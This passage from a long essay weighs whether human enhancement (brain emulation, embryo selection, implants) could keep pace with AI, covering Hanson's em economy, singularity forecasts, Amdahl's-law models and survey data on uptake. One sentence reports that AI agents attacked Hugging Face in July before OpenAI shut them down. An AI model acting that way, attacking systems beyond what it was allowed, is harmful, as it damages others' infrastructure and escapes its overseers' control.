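The September map prompted another round of demonstrations, in which hobbyists connected models of the male fly's nervous system to video games. Mineault checked the ones whose code he could find and concluded that most did not complete the loop from sensing to acting. The maker of one that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber admitted that it had learned only one track and made little use of its visual input. Mapping the nerve cord is still progress, because a model that includes it could move a body through the fly's own motor circuits.

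None of these projects has matched a particular animal. Sandberg and Bostrom reserve the term "individual brain emulation" for a model whose activity resembles the original brain's more than any other brain's. They suggest a test in which a researcher trains a fly to avoid a certain smell, scans its brain and checks whether the model avoids the smell while a model of an untrained fly does not. This test would not work on Eon's fly, because it largely lacks learning and its parts come from different animals. The mouse project came closer in one respect, because the team recorded neurons in the living mouse before slicing the same tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues call such matched data exceptionally rare.

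### An economy of copied minds

In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson explores what would follow if brain emulation eventually worked for humans. He calls an emulation that can do a person's job an "em." He mostly sets aside whether ems are conscious and asks how supply and demand would change once software could work like a person.

A new human lawyer takes decades to grow up and train, but an em, a human mind emulated on a computer, can be copied whenever there is hardware to run it on. If legal work sells for $200 an hour and the hardware costs $5 an hour, each extra copy earns $195 an hour for whoever runs it. People therefore keep making copies until the price of legal work barely covers the hardware. The same happens in every job that ems can do, so wages drop to the cost of running an em, far below what a biological human needs to live on.

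Once competition pushes the price of work down to the running cost of the best em in a trade, an em who gets 10 percent less done per hour can't pay for its own hardware. Employers therefore keep copying the most productive people, and Hanson expects most ems to descend from a few hundred originals. Copies of one person form a clan with unusually high trust among its members. An em can also copy itself for an afternoon's work, then end the copy or retire it to a slow speed that is cheap to run.

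Many ems would run about a thousand times faster than a brain, so they would live through a subjective year in under nine hours. Hanson thinks the economy might double every month or so. Ordinary humans would lose nearly all their jobs, but those who owned property or shares could become rich as the economy grew. Those who owned nothing would depend on charity or the state.

The scenario requires four conditions to hold. Some highly capable people must agree to a scan, probably a destructive one. Ems must remain hard to redesign, or their owners would soon turn them into something less human. Governments and clans must fail to restrict copying, because limiting the number of copies could keep wages up. Hardware must also be cheap. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain would need 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. If a human neuron needs no more than that, a human brain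 would fill between 4,500 and 9,000 of the largest AI chips of 2025. At an illustrative $2 an hour per chip, one em would cost $9,000 to $18,000 an hour, so hardware costs would have to fall about a thousandfold for it to undercut someone earning $10 an hour.

The most doubtful assumption is that emulation will arrive before other AI can do human work. Hanson defended it with an informal survey of AI researchers, who typically said their own fields had come 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability in the previous twenty years. At that rate, the rest would take two to four centuries. Sandberg and Bostrom were more cautious. They thought emulation had a clearer goal than AI, where there was no way to measure how far off success was, but they said AI might overtake emulation.

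Companies already sell AI software that writes code and does other skilled work, and nobody had to scan a brain to make it. Hanson's reasoning about copying ems, or emulated human brains, also applies to this software, because copying an AI model costs as little as copying an em. The difference is that the AI model has no human original. If AI can do a job for $5 an hour, nobody will hire an em that costs more to run, however gifted the person it was copied from.

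AI has already brought uploading closer by tracing neurons and correcting brain maps, and it might bring it closer still. But uploading would then arrive in an economy with plenty of cheap, copyable AI workers and little need for human ones. People might still upload to live longer or think faster, but they would have to pay for the hardware from savings, because their labour would no longer cover it.

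## Whether enhanced humans could keep pace with AI

Embryo selection, gene editing and implants, like uploading, may come too late to matter beside AI. Every convergence scenario assumes that some way of enhancing humans succeeds before AI overtakes people, or soon enough afterwards for them to catch up. The best-known predicted dates for convergence come mostly from trends in computer hardware, which are a poor guide to how fast anyone can improve a brain.

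### Where the dates came from

In 1965, Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. Vinge quoted this forecast in 1993, along with Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. To avoid an open-ended forecast, Vinge gave fixed dates, 2005 to 2030. Most participants in the 1992 workshop he cited expected computers to match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, nearly the same period. Vinge thought developing the software would involve many false starts, so thinking machines would come only after hardware was much more powerful than the brain.

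Kurzweil's date for human-level AI also began as a hardware forecast. Orf (2026) reports in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, a Croatian reprint of a *Popular Mechanics* article, that in 1999 Kurzweil expected human-level AI once technology could perform a trillion operations a second, which he put at 2029. The fastest supercomputers had already reached that speed by 1999, so the threshold makes sense only for cheap machines. Ordinary graphics cards passed it years ago.

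Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* kept the 2029 date and added a merger of humans and computers around 2045. The economist John Quiggin reviewed the book when it came out and reprinted the review in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026). He identified Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, as the key to the argument about AI. Moore's law gives some support to a date for AI, but better chips don't by themselves connect brains to computers. Kurzweil still stood by his forecast in September 2026 and expected human intelligence to grow as much as a millionfold by 2045, according to ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026).

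In 2017 Altman reported a range of 2025 to 2075 for the merge of humans and machines, but gave no derivation. The guesses behind that range also covered the year AI would leave people behind if no merge happened. Altman called the combined growth in hardware and in the number of AI researchers a "double exponential", but multiplying two exponentials only gives a faster exponential, since e^(pt) × e^(qt) = e^((p+q)t). A true double exponential requires the growth rate itself to keep rising, as it might if AI sped up AI research.

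### How they look in December 2026

Vinge's window closes in four years, and Kurzweil's first date is three years away. Whether either man is right will depend partly on what people agree to count as the singularity. Altman said in July 2026 that humanity was in the singularity, but by 6 December he was saying it was "on the eve" of it, as Sanders reported. The analyst Brian Jackson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did neither, and OpenAI shut them down.

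Both forecasts' predictions about AI look much more plausible than they did ten years ago. AI now produces new research mathematics, although it still falls short of a competent employee at some office work. The predictions about enhancing humans look less plausible. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence would probably be easier than building AI, but AI has advanced much further than any technique for improving the brain. No working device comes close to the brain link required for the merger Kurzweil predicted.

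Good's forecast of superhuman AI was too early, which fits the comparison in Quiggin's subtitle to fusion power, always twenty years away. More recent forecasters have tended to underestimate the pace of progress. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In November, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts that speedup several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers had considered too fast.

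### Two curves

A simple model shows what enhancement would have to achieve. Suppose that human ability H and AI ability A both grow exponentially, at rates h and a:

H(t) = H₀e^(ht) and A(t) = A₀e^(at)

The ratio of AI ability to human ability then grows at the rate a − h. If AI starts behind and a is larger than h, AI draws level after T years:

T = ln(H₀/A₀) / (a − h)

For illustration, suppose AI starts at a quarter of human ability and doubles every year. The table shows how long different kinds of enhancement would delay AI from overtaking humans.

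| Enhancement | Years until AI draws level |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| One-off gain of 50 percent | 2.6 |
| One-off doubling | 3 |
| Steady growth at a tenth of AI's rate | 2.2 |
| Steady growth at half of AI's rate | 4 |
| Steady growth at AI's rate | Never |

A one-time enhancement, however large, would only delay the point at which AI overtakes humans. To stay ahead, people would have to keep improving at least as fast as AI does. If AI is already ahead, they would have to improve faster than it until they caught up.

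The millionfold gain Kurzweil predicts by 2045 would require about twenty doublings, or roughly one a year. Choosing among ten embryos adds about seven IQ points. If every couple did this in every generation, the average would rise by little more than a quarter of a point a year, assuming 25-year generations. Implants have not yet raised the mental ability of any healthy person.

AI is improving much faster than humans on the measures that exist. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that AI's "time horizon" had doubled about every seven months for six years. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that AI can complete half the time. A later analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, found that it doubled about every 3.5 months among more recent models, or about tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped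 up* found that the best score on an index combining many benchmarks rose almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before.

Tests can barely keep up with AI's progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues described the capabilities that matter for AI research as increasingly hard to measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

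### Why one scale is too simple

None of these figures can be used directly in the formula. An IQ ranks a person against other people and has no true zero, so someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. Similarly, an AI whose time horizon has grown from eight hours to 16 is not necessarily twice as able. The growth rate of "ability" depends on the unit, and no unit in use applies equally well to enhanced people and to AI.

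Computers also overtake people at different times in different skills. They passed people at arithmetic decades ago and are passing them at research mathematics now, but other skills may take much longer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up using measures that mostly covered programming and mathematics, and it says the speed-up might not extend to tasks whose results are harder to check.

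Faster thinking is also not necessarily better thinking. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight, even after a thousand years of a dog's experience. He called a mind that is merely fast "weakly" superhuman and thought that "strong" superhumanity would be profoundly different. An enhancement that made people think twice as fast might therefore not help with problems they couldn't solve at any speed.

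Even so, enhanced humans and AI can be compared one task at a time. On most measured tasks, AI improves noticeably within months, whereas genetic enhancement takes a generation. People would keep their lead only on tasks where AI stops improving well below human level, or where something raises human performance just as quickly.

### The slow part of a joint system

A supporter of the merge could object that people and AI would be partners, so the ability that counts is that of the pair. The computer architect Gene Amdahl worked out a rule in 1967 for computers in which only part of a job can be sped up, and it applies here too. Let s be the share of the work, measured in human working time, that stays with the person, and let k be how many times faster AI does the rest:

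speed-up = 1 / [s + (1 − s)/k]

Suppose a job would take 100 hours of human work. If a person keeps 10 of those hours, s is 0.1. AI does the other 90 hours of work a hundred times faster, in 0.9 hours, so the job now takes 10.9 hours, a speed-up of about 9. Even with an infinitely fast AI, the speed-up could not exceed 10, because the person's 10 hours would remain.

| AI's speed advantage (k) | Person at normal speed | Person twice as fast | No person |
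|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 7.1 | 10 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 16.9 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 19.6 | 1,000 |

This is a better argument for enhancement than the two curves offer, because the faster AI gets, the more a faster human partner adds to the total. With k at 100, doubling the person's speed would raise the total by 85 percent, while doubling AI's speed again would raise it by only about 4 percent.

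But the last column rises much more. Doubling the person's speed raises the ceiling from 10 to 20, while removing the person removes the ceiling altogether. When AI is ten times faster than a human, keeping the human roughly halves the speed of the whole. When AI is a thousand times faster, keeping the human reduces that speed by 99 percent. As AI gets faster, anyone competing on speed alone would have more reason to remove the human, enhanced or not.

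Running many jobs at once doesn't avoid the limit. A person can start a second job while AI works on the first, but each job still takes 10 hours of that person's attention, so the person can finish at most ten in 100 hours. The way to avoid the limit is to reduce s by giving AI more of the work, until the person contributes very little.

The formula also leaves out quality. A slower system that includes a person is better if the person catches a mistake that would have ruined the job. But in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, adding a human usually worsened performance when the AI alone did better than the human alone.

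### How much work is left to people

Mathematics shows how small the human share of the work can become. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of results from an internal model, many with formal proofs that a computer can check, so nobody has to read every line before trusting them. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, a report by Retraction Watch, says the set included solutions or progress on 372 problems. People still had some of the work to do, as OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

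Most research can't be checked automatically. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI measured how well AI agents handle its own research. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October agents worked without human intervention to complete 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. The mix of tasks also changed, so part of the rise may reflect better choices about what to delegate.

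Success rates vary widely around the average. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives a success rate of 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. Other tests have found similar unevenness. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November trial of six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although those two models lead its capabilities index.

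If AI gets work right 46 percent of the time, an employer still needs someone to identify the 54 percent it gets wrong. In an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. It also expected the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks, as Amdahl's formula predicts.

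The human share is nevertheless shrinking quickly. Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Leading a task meant completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. If AI did that 26 percent instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work overall would go only 1.35 times faster. Any larger speedup would require AI to help people with the work they still lead.

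METR spent eleven weeks studying AI's overall effect on the pace of AI research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence its researchers found most informative, because Anthropic had the right to redact it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively credited AI with 80 percent of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The acceleration is more certain than its size, and research with vaguer goals may have gained less.

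### What a doubling of progress requires

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must be working if overall progress has doubled. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so labour would have to speed up four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times because new ideas get harder to find.

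That figure is a rough guess. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the required speed-up at about five times. On either estimate, people have to work many times faster to double the overall pace.

The square-root rule would also apply to enhanced researchers. If everyone in a laboratory thought twice as fast, its output would rise by about 41 percent, unless it also bought more computers. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up from using AI, and no implant or genetic technique has come near that. For now, AI increases a researcher's output more than any other technology, though it is also taking over the researcher's job.

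Opinions differ on where this leads. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger even to sustain itself, though he stresses that he could be wrong, and his article appeared before METR's assessment. He still expects extremely rapid progress by the standards of other technologies. Even without an intelligence explosion, enhancement has a timing problem, because AI can pull away from people who improve once a generation.

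### AI could speed up enhancement

The two-curve model treats h and a as independent, but AI might raise both. Vinge expected advances in AI to help amplify people, and AI has already made brain mapping much cheaper. An AI scientist might also find the genetic variants behind intelligence, or solve the cell biology problems that are holding back repeated embryo selection. Kurzweil expects AI to help medicine reach "longevity escape velocity" by 2032, when science would add at least a year of healthy life for every year lived. The scientists in Gefen (2026), *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, are far from convinced. Longer lives would give people more time to wait for an enhancement, but would not make them faster.

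Amdahl's law applies to biology too, because the steps that AI can't shorten limit the overall speed-up. Suppose a genetic technique needs five years of laboratory work, followed by 25 years for the first children to grow up and train. If AI finished the laboratory work overnight, the total would fall from 30 years to 25, a speed-up of 1.2 times. Implants for adults involve shorter waits, though surgeons still have to operate on people and observe the results.

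Uploading is the exception, because AI might revise a mind running as software about as fast as it revised other software, and h could then approach a. This is the best answer to the two-curve model, but it works by giving up the slow part, the biological brain.

Timing is also a problem, because an AI that could compress decades of neuroscience into a few years would already have overtaken human neuroscientists. Enhancement would then arrive after AI was ahead, and people would have to improve faster than AI to catch up.

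### AI could slow down

Human enhancement would have more time to keep pace if companies or governments slowed AI development. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Altman said in December that he was not very confident that fully automated AI self-improvement would go well for people, and that it would need limits on "how fast and how far" it could go.

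If the limit he wants on AI's intelligence relative to people were binding, it would set a equal to h in the two-curve model. The gap would stay fixed, and every gain in human ability would let AI advance by the same proportion. To enforce the limit, regulators would need a common scale for human and AI ability, which nobody has.

A partial slowdown in AI development can shift computing power to other models. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after finding signs of dangerous hacking ability. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the training workloads OpenAI examined, but other models took up about 85 percent of what was freed. AI development could similarly shift between companies or countries if only some of them slowed down. A slowdown long enough for genetic enhancement would also have to last for decades, whereas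 OpenAI's pause in training its latest models lasted two weeks.

### Some decisions may stay with people

Speed matters less where people want a human to decide. Defendants may want a human judge, and voters may want human representatives, even if software could reach the same decisions sooner. At OpenAI, people still choose the research priorities and decide whether to deploy a system. In such cases human involvement is part of what people value, so automating the decision would not give them the same service faster.

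The wish for a human judge is a good reason to expect some human work to survive, but a weaker reason to expect people to keep pace with AI, since an unenhanced judge can satisfy it. The argument also depends on the judge understanding the case. OpenAI's researchers still complain about the agents' poor research judgment, but one researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last.

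Enhancement might help people understand their decisions, but AI could send them too many for this to be enough. Someone who makes ten decisions in an eight-hour day can spend 48 minutes on each. If AI sends a thousand, that falls to about 29 seconds, and doubling the person's speed would be equivalent to giving them about 58 seconds for each.

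## When the last unaugmented generation would be

The phrase "last unaugmented generation" can mean several things, such as the last generation born before enhancement exists or the last unaugmented generation to do the world's leading intellectual work. People who use it rarely say which they mean. These milestones could be decades apart, and some may never happen. Augmentation here means genetic techniques, brain implants and uploading, and includes phones and chatbots only where noted.

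### How the idea developed

An early version of the idea was about death. The Australian writer Damien Broderick used it as the title of his book on ageing research, *The last mortal generation* (1999). A review he shared on a mailing list, in *as others see us* (2000), quotes his suggestion that people then alive might be "the last humans in history doomed to perish" because they could do nothing about it. More than twenty years later, the futurists Cordeiro and Wood dedicated a book to the first generation of immortal humans and hoped that people were now on the threshold between that generation and the last mortal one. The expected transition had thus moved later as time passed.

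Also in 1999, Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described a late twenty-first century in which most people have neural implants or run as software. The rest are called MOSHs, short for "mostly original substrate humans", where "substrate" means the material a mind runs on. They still exist in his scenario for 2099.

Gregory Stock of UCLA expected the change to come through genetics. In *The Last Human* (2002), he predicted that people would alter their descendants until those descendants were no longer human in the present sense, which he called a "pseudoextinction" because the lineage would continue. Stock thought direct changes to inherited DNA might be one or two decades away. Within that period, He Jiankui announced the birth of his gene-edited twins, but changing a single gene is far less than the self-design Stock had in mind.

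The environmental writer Bill McKibben agreed that such techniques were close and wanted people to refuse them. When he was promoting his 2003 book *Enough*, the Center for Genetics and Society reported his warning that "our grandchildren could become the first genetically modified generation". Their parents' generation would then be the last unmodified one. In *Design-a-kid* (2003), McKibben argued that humans are special because they can decide against doing something they could do, and gave the example of a working dam in Maine that the American government blew up to let fish through. Stock saw little such restraint in history, and pointed to the hunters who first reached the Americas and soon wiped out the mammoths.

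The Texas Observer's *The End of Genetic Innocence* objected to McKibben's claim that people today happen to be alive just when technological change "spikes", because every generation has believed it lived at a special moment. The objection is a good reason to ask for a date and a mechanism, but it doesn't refute anyone who supplies them.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari gave a rough date in *Homo Deus*, a talk from February 2017, when he said that humans like his listeners would disappear "in a century or two at most". In the same talk he said, "We are probably one of the last generations of homo sapiens." According to TechTalks' *AI, big data and the future of humanity*, he used that sentence again to open *Will the Future Be Human?*, his talk at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 24 January 2018.

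At 25 years to a generation, a century or two is four to eight generations, so Harari could be right even if a baby born today has ordinary human great-great-grandchildren. He also warned in Davos that if too few people controlled the world's data, humanity would split into different species. Some *Homo sapiens* would remain after such a split unless every branch changed, so the warning doesn't quite fit his opening sentence.

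More recent writers treat the present as a last chance to choose. Al-Rodhan (2025), in *Homo HURAQUS 2050*, suggests that humanity may be the last species "with the opportunity to choose a different path" before a hybrid successor emerges, perhaps within a few decades. The technology executive David Vivancos (2025), looking ahead to 2035, expects individuals to have to choose between augmentation and remaining "classic humans".

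In 2025 Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, said on a podcast that he wanted to wait to have children until brain-computer interfaces such as Neuralink's worked, because very young brains adapt so readily. If he is right about early childhood, today's adults and children born a few years too soon would never use the interfaces as well as people who grew up with them.

### Four meanings

The writers above are talking about different things. "Last unaugmented generation" could mean any of the following, where a cohort is all the people born in the same period:

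- the last cohort born before enhancement exists;
- the last cohort in which most people stay unaugmented for life;
- the last generation in which unaugmented people do the leading intellectual work;
- the last unaugmented people alive, a group that ends when its final member dies.

When the last unaugmented generation was born depends almost entirely on what counts as enhancement. If chatbots count, its youngest members were born in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and are now about four. If phones count, that generation is older. On Andy Clark's view that people have always built tools into their thinking, it lived before writing. Even under a strict definition, enhancement may have already begun, because companies sell embryo selection for intelligence and some of the resulting children have been born. If the definition requires a proven gain of, say, 15 IQ points, the date could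 still be in the future. But the first enhanced birth would make little immediate difference to anyone else.

A more useful question is whether most members of a cohort stay unaugmented for life, but nobody can answer it for certain until those members are old. The answer also depends heavily on whether adults can adopt the technique.

AI could take the lead in intellectual work from unaugmented people even if no one were augmented. If AI came to do nearly all the important work in mathematics, for example, today's mathematicians would be the last to lead the field, even if their children were also unaugmented. Without such AI, augmented people could take the lead long before they were a majority, since a small number of people do most of the leading work in any field.

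Harari's sentence, taken literally, implies the death of the last unaugmented person, which is the hardest of these events to bring about. A single family can postpone it indefinitely if each generation refuses enhancement and has children.

### An illustrative uptake curve

A simple model shows how far apart the dates can be. Suppose that uptake follows a logistic curve, which starts slowly, climbs fastest in the middle and then levels off:

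u(t) = 0.9 / (1 + e^(−0.2(t − 2050)))

Here u(t) is the share of people able to take up enhancement who have done so by year t. The curve uses three invented values. Its midpoint is 2050, its growth rate is 0.2 a year, and its ceiling is 90 percent, so 10 percent always refuse. With these values, uptake climbs from 9 percent in 2039 to 81 percent in 2061.

If adults can adopt the technique, u(t) applies to everyone alive. If it works only at birth, u(t) applies to each year's newborns, and the rest of the population changes only as older people die. Suppose also that the number of births is the same every year and everyone lives for 80 years. The enhanced share of the living in year T is then the average of the curve over the previous 80 years:

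E(T) = (1/80) ∫ u(t) dt, from t = T − 80 to t = T

| Year | Share of the living enhanced, if adults can adopt | Share of the living enhanced, if only newborns can |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 11% | 0.7% |
| 2050 | 45% | 4% |
| 2060 | 79% | 12% |
| 2070 | 88% | 23% |
| 2090 | 90% | 45% |
| 2100 | 90% | 56% |
| 2130 | 90% | 86% |

Enhanced people would become a majority around 2051 if adults can adopt the technique, and around 2094 if they can't. Faster uptake would barely change the later date. Even if all willing parents started using the technique on the same day in 2050, enhanced people would take 44 years to make up half the population. With 80-year lifespans, 40 years of births make up half the population, but only 90 percent of those children would be enhanced. If everyone lived to 100, enhanced people would become a majority around 2106.

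The birth year of the last cohort to stay mostly unaugmented for life depends on the age at which people can adopt enhancement. If enhancement works only at birth, that cohort is born around 2051. If adults can adopt it at any age, most members of a cohort will do so provided the adoption curve passes 50 percent before they turn 80, so the last mostly unaugmented cohort was born around 1971. Someone born in 1990 belongs to a mostly unaugmented cohort under the first assumption and a mostly augmented one under the second. The 1971 date assumes that people of 79 adopt as readily as everyone else. If nobody adopted after 50, it would move to about 2001.

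Enhanced people could take the lead in intellectual work before they become a majority, even if enhancement works only at birth. On this curve, 5 percent of newborns are enhanced by about 2036, and those children would turn 30 around 2066.

If 10 percent of people always refuse augmentation, there will never be a last unaugmented generation. If acceptance eventually reached 100 percent, with 100 million births a year, the number of unaugmented newborns would fall below one a year around 2142, and the last of them would live until about 2222.

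The ceiling matters more than the midpoint. With a ceiling of 60 percent, the majority would arrive around 2058 with adult uptake and 2117 without it. With a ceiling below 50 percent, there would never be a majority. A growth rate of 0.2 may also be much too high for anything that requires IVF. Stock wrote in 2002 that IVF accounted for fewer than 1 percent of American births. By 2023 the figure was about 2.6 percent, which suggests a growth rate nearer 0.05. At that rate, uptake would take nearly 90 years to climb from 9 to 81 percent.

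### What would drive uptake

Competition could make people adopt an enhancement they would rather do without. Stock's example is erythropoietin, a banned drug that can raise an athlete's endurance by 10 to 15 percent. Once some cyclists use it, others must use it to keep up. Expulsions and withdrawals during the scandal over the drug reduced the 1998 Tour de France from 21 teams to 14. Stock saw professional sport as a preview of what would happen when workers and students could buy safe enhancers.

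A college with a fixed number of places likewise can't admit more students when all its applicants get smarter. If every child in a school gained 7 IQ points except one of average ability, that child would fall from the middle of the class to about the 32nd percentile. McKibben feared that this would start an "arms race" in which parents had to engineer their children or feel guilty of neglect, as Gessert notes in a review of *Enough*. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, accuses Herasight and similar companies of already pressing parents to help their children compete from the start of life.

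The arms race might also make some parents wait to have children. Sparrow (2019) argues in *Yesterday's Child* that a genetic enhancement given at conception could be out of date by the time the child grew up. In a review of *Enough* excerpted by Seton Hill University (2003), David Gelernter imagines parents who buy their child 25 extra IQ points, only for a 50-point boost to be available when that child becomes a parent. The child would then be as far behind the next generation as unaugmented people were behind the child. The year of a person's enhancement could then matter more than whether they had one. Wang's plan to delay having children is a sensible response to rapid improvement, but parents who always expect something better next year could wait until they are too old.

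Price limits who can join the competition. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, observes that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. But high prices don't always confine a product to the rich. Stock cites the roughly 400,000 cosmetic operations performed in the United States in 1994. Insurance rarely paid for them, yet two-thirds were on people with family incomes under $50,000.

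Military demand could support a technique through its early, expensive years. Vinge expected military advantage to defeat any ban, and armed forces have given pilots stimulants since the Second World War. They would probably prefer techniques that work in adults, because an enhanced embryo would take about two decades to become a soldier. But soldiers are a tiny share of any large population, so military use would affect early adoption far more than the share of people who are eventually augmented.

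### What would hold it back

Laws already slow some techniques. Editing human embryos is illegal in most jurisdictions, according to the Progress Educational Trust, and most countries have rules that distinguish medical from non-medical uses of embryo selection. American parents face few such limits. In *Embryo Genetic Screening Polling and Policies*, Brown (2025) proposes that Congress ban or restrict the sale of tests that claim to predict an embryo's intelligence. Even laws much weaker than a blockade of genetic research can keep a technique rare for decades by making it expensive or forcing parents to travel. Stock thought that preventing people from reworking human biology would require such a blockade, which may be true of stopping it permanently.

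A law against enhancement must define enhancement. McKibben saw no obvious line between repairing a child and improving one, so he opposed some genetic changes meant to prevent disease. Salon's *Faster! Stronger! Less human!* (2003) replied that society can draw a line wherever it likes, as it does when it treats abortion at three months differently from abortion at eight months. The reply is legally sound, but a ban would still be hard to enforce if the same test gave results for both heart disease and IQ.

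Other people object on behalf of the child. In *Random Genes vs. Designer Kids*, an exchange with the journalist Ronald Bailey, McKibben argues that designing a child gives parents unprecedented power over another person, because nobody can rebel against the proteins in their own cells. Bailey answers that no child consents to random genes either, and that a reasonable person would welcome 20 more IQ points or protection from cancer. His answer is more convincing for general abilities than for McKibben's example of parents who want an especially devout child. If enhancement works only at birth, the 10 percent who refuse in the model are likewise parents deciding for their children, who stay unaugmented whether they like it or not.

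McKibben traces his case for restraint partly to the biblical God who finished creating the world and rested. He writes that this tradition has never disappeared but has "never carried the day" either. Religious refusal could therefore reduce the maximum share of people who accept enhancement without preventing an enhanced majority.

### Surveys on brain implants

Support for an implant depends a good deal on how pollsters describe it. Pew Research Center (2016) asked Americans about a device that would give them "a much improved ability to concentrate and process information". About 32 percent would want it and 66 percent would not. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) again found that few people wanted a chip to improve their thinking, and that a majority thought widespread use would be bad for society. Gizmodo adds that about 60 percent would be comfortable with one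 if they could turn its effects on and off, and 53 percent if it needed no surgery. Support was 77 percent for medical uses, such as helping paralysed people move.

In 2024, YouGov's *Computer chip technology* reported answers to a simpler question from 17 countries and territories: if the technology reached the commercial stage, "would you consider getting a chip implanted in your brain?" Twenty percent said they would, including 25 percent of men and 15 percent of women. The figure was 38 percent in India and 11 percent in the United States and Britain. The American result is lower than Pew's 32 percent in 2016, but YouGov mentioned no benefit in its question, so the gap doesn't prove that opinion changed.

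In November 2026, EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 39% Would Use Noninvasive Brain Devices* reported the newest figures, from a survey of 500 American consumers by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Thirty-nine percent were interested in noninvasive brain sensing for sleep, focus or mood, and 29 percent would use devices controlled by thought. These figures are weak evidence about enhancement, because a headband that tracks sleep doesn't raise anyone's mental abilities. But they suggest that brain devices are easier to sell if they don't require surgery.

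None of these questions concerned a device already on sale and used safely for years. If the share never rose above 20 percent, augmented people would never be a majority, but people's answers might change once their colleagues had implants.

### Surveys on embryo selection

Embryo selection is more popular, at least among people told to imagine that they are already having IVF. Awad, Colombatto and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,467 American adults for *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits*. About half said whether they would test embryos for four attributes, and the others chose between pairs of embryos with different genetic risks. The University of Oxford reports the results in *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits*.

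| Attribute | Would test for it | Drop in the chance of choosing an embryo at raised risk |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 79% | 40 points |
| Low IQ | 65% | 32 points |
| Antisocial behaviour | 58% | 36 points |
| Vision impairment | 55% | 19 points |

People were less willing to test for low IQ than for heart disease, but once they had the information, they avoided both risks to a similar degree. A sample of 623 adults in China showed the same pattern. Stock had argued that people's use of existing technologies is a better guide than their answers to pollsters. The difference between the two halves of this experiment slightly supports his argument, though both halves were hypothetical. The scenarios also made the predictions look more reliable than real ones, which are much weaker for siblings.

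The wording probably raised the numbers. Awad and colleagues asked about avoiding low IQ, whereas earlier surveys asked about selecting for high IQ. Many people may see the first as protecting a child and the second as showing off. An earlier survey in *Science* asked about improving a child's chances of attending a top-100 American college. Laboratory Equipment's *Survey* reports that 38 percent would use embryo screening for this and 28 percent would use gene editing, while the Progress Educational Trust reports 43 percent and a third. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Imagine you could select your future child based on likely intelligence* notes that the researchers deliberately set a low bar for their 6,823 respondents.

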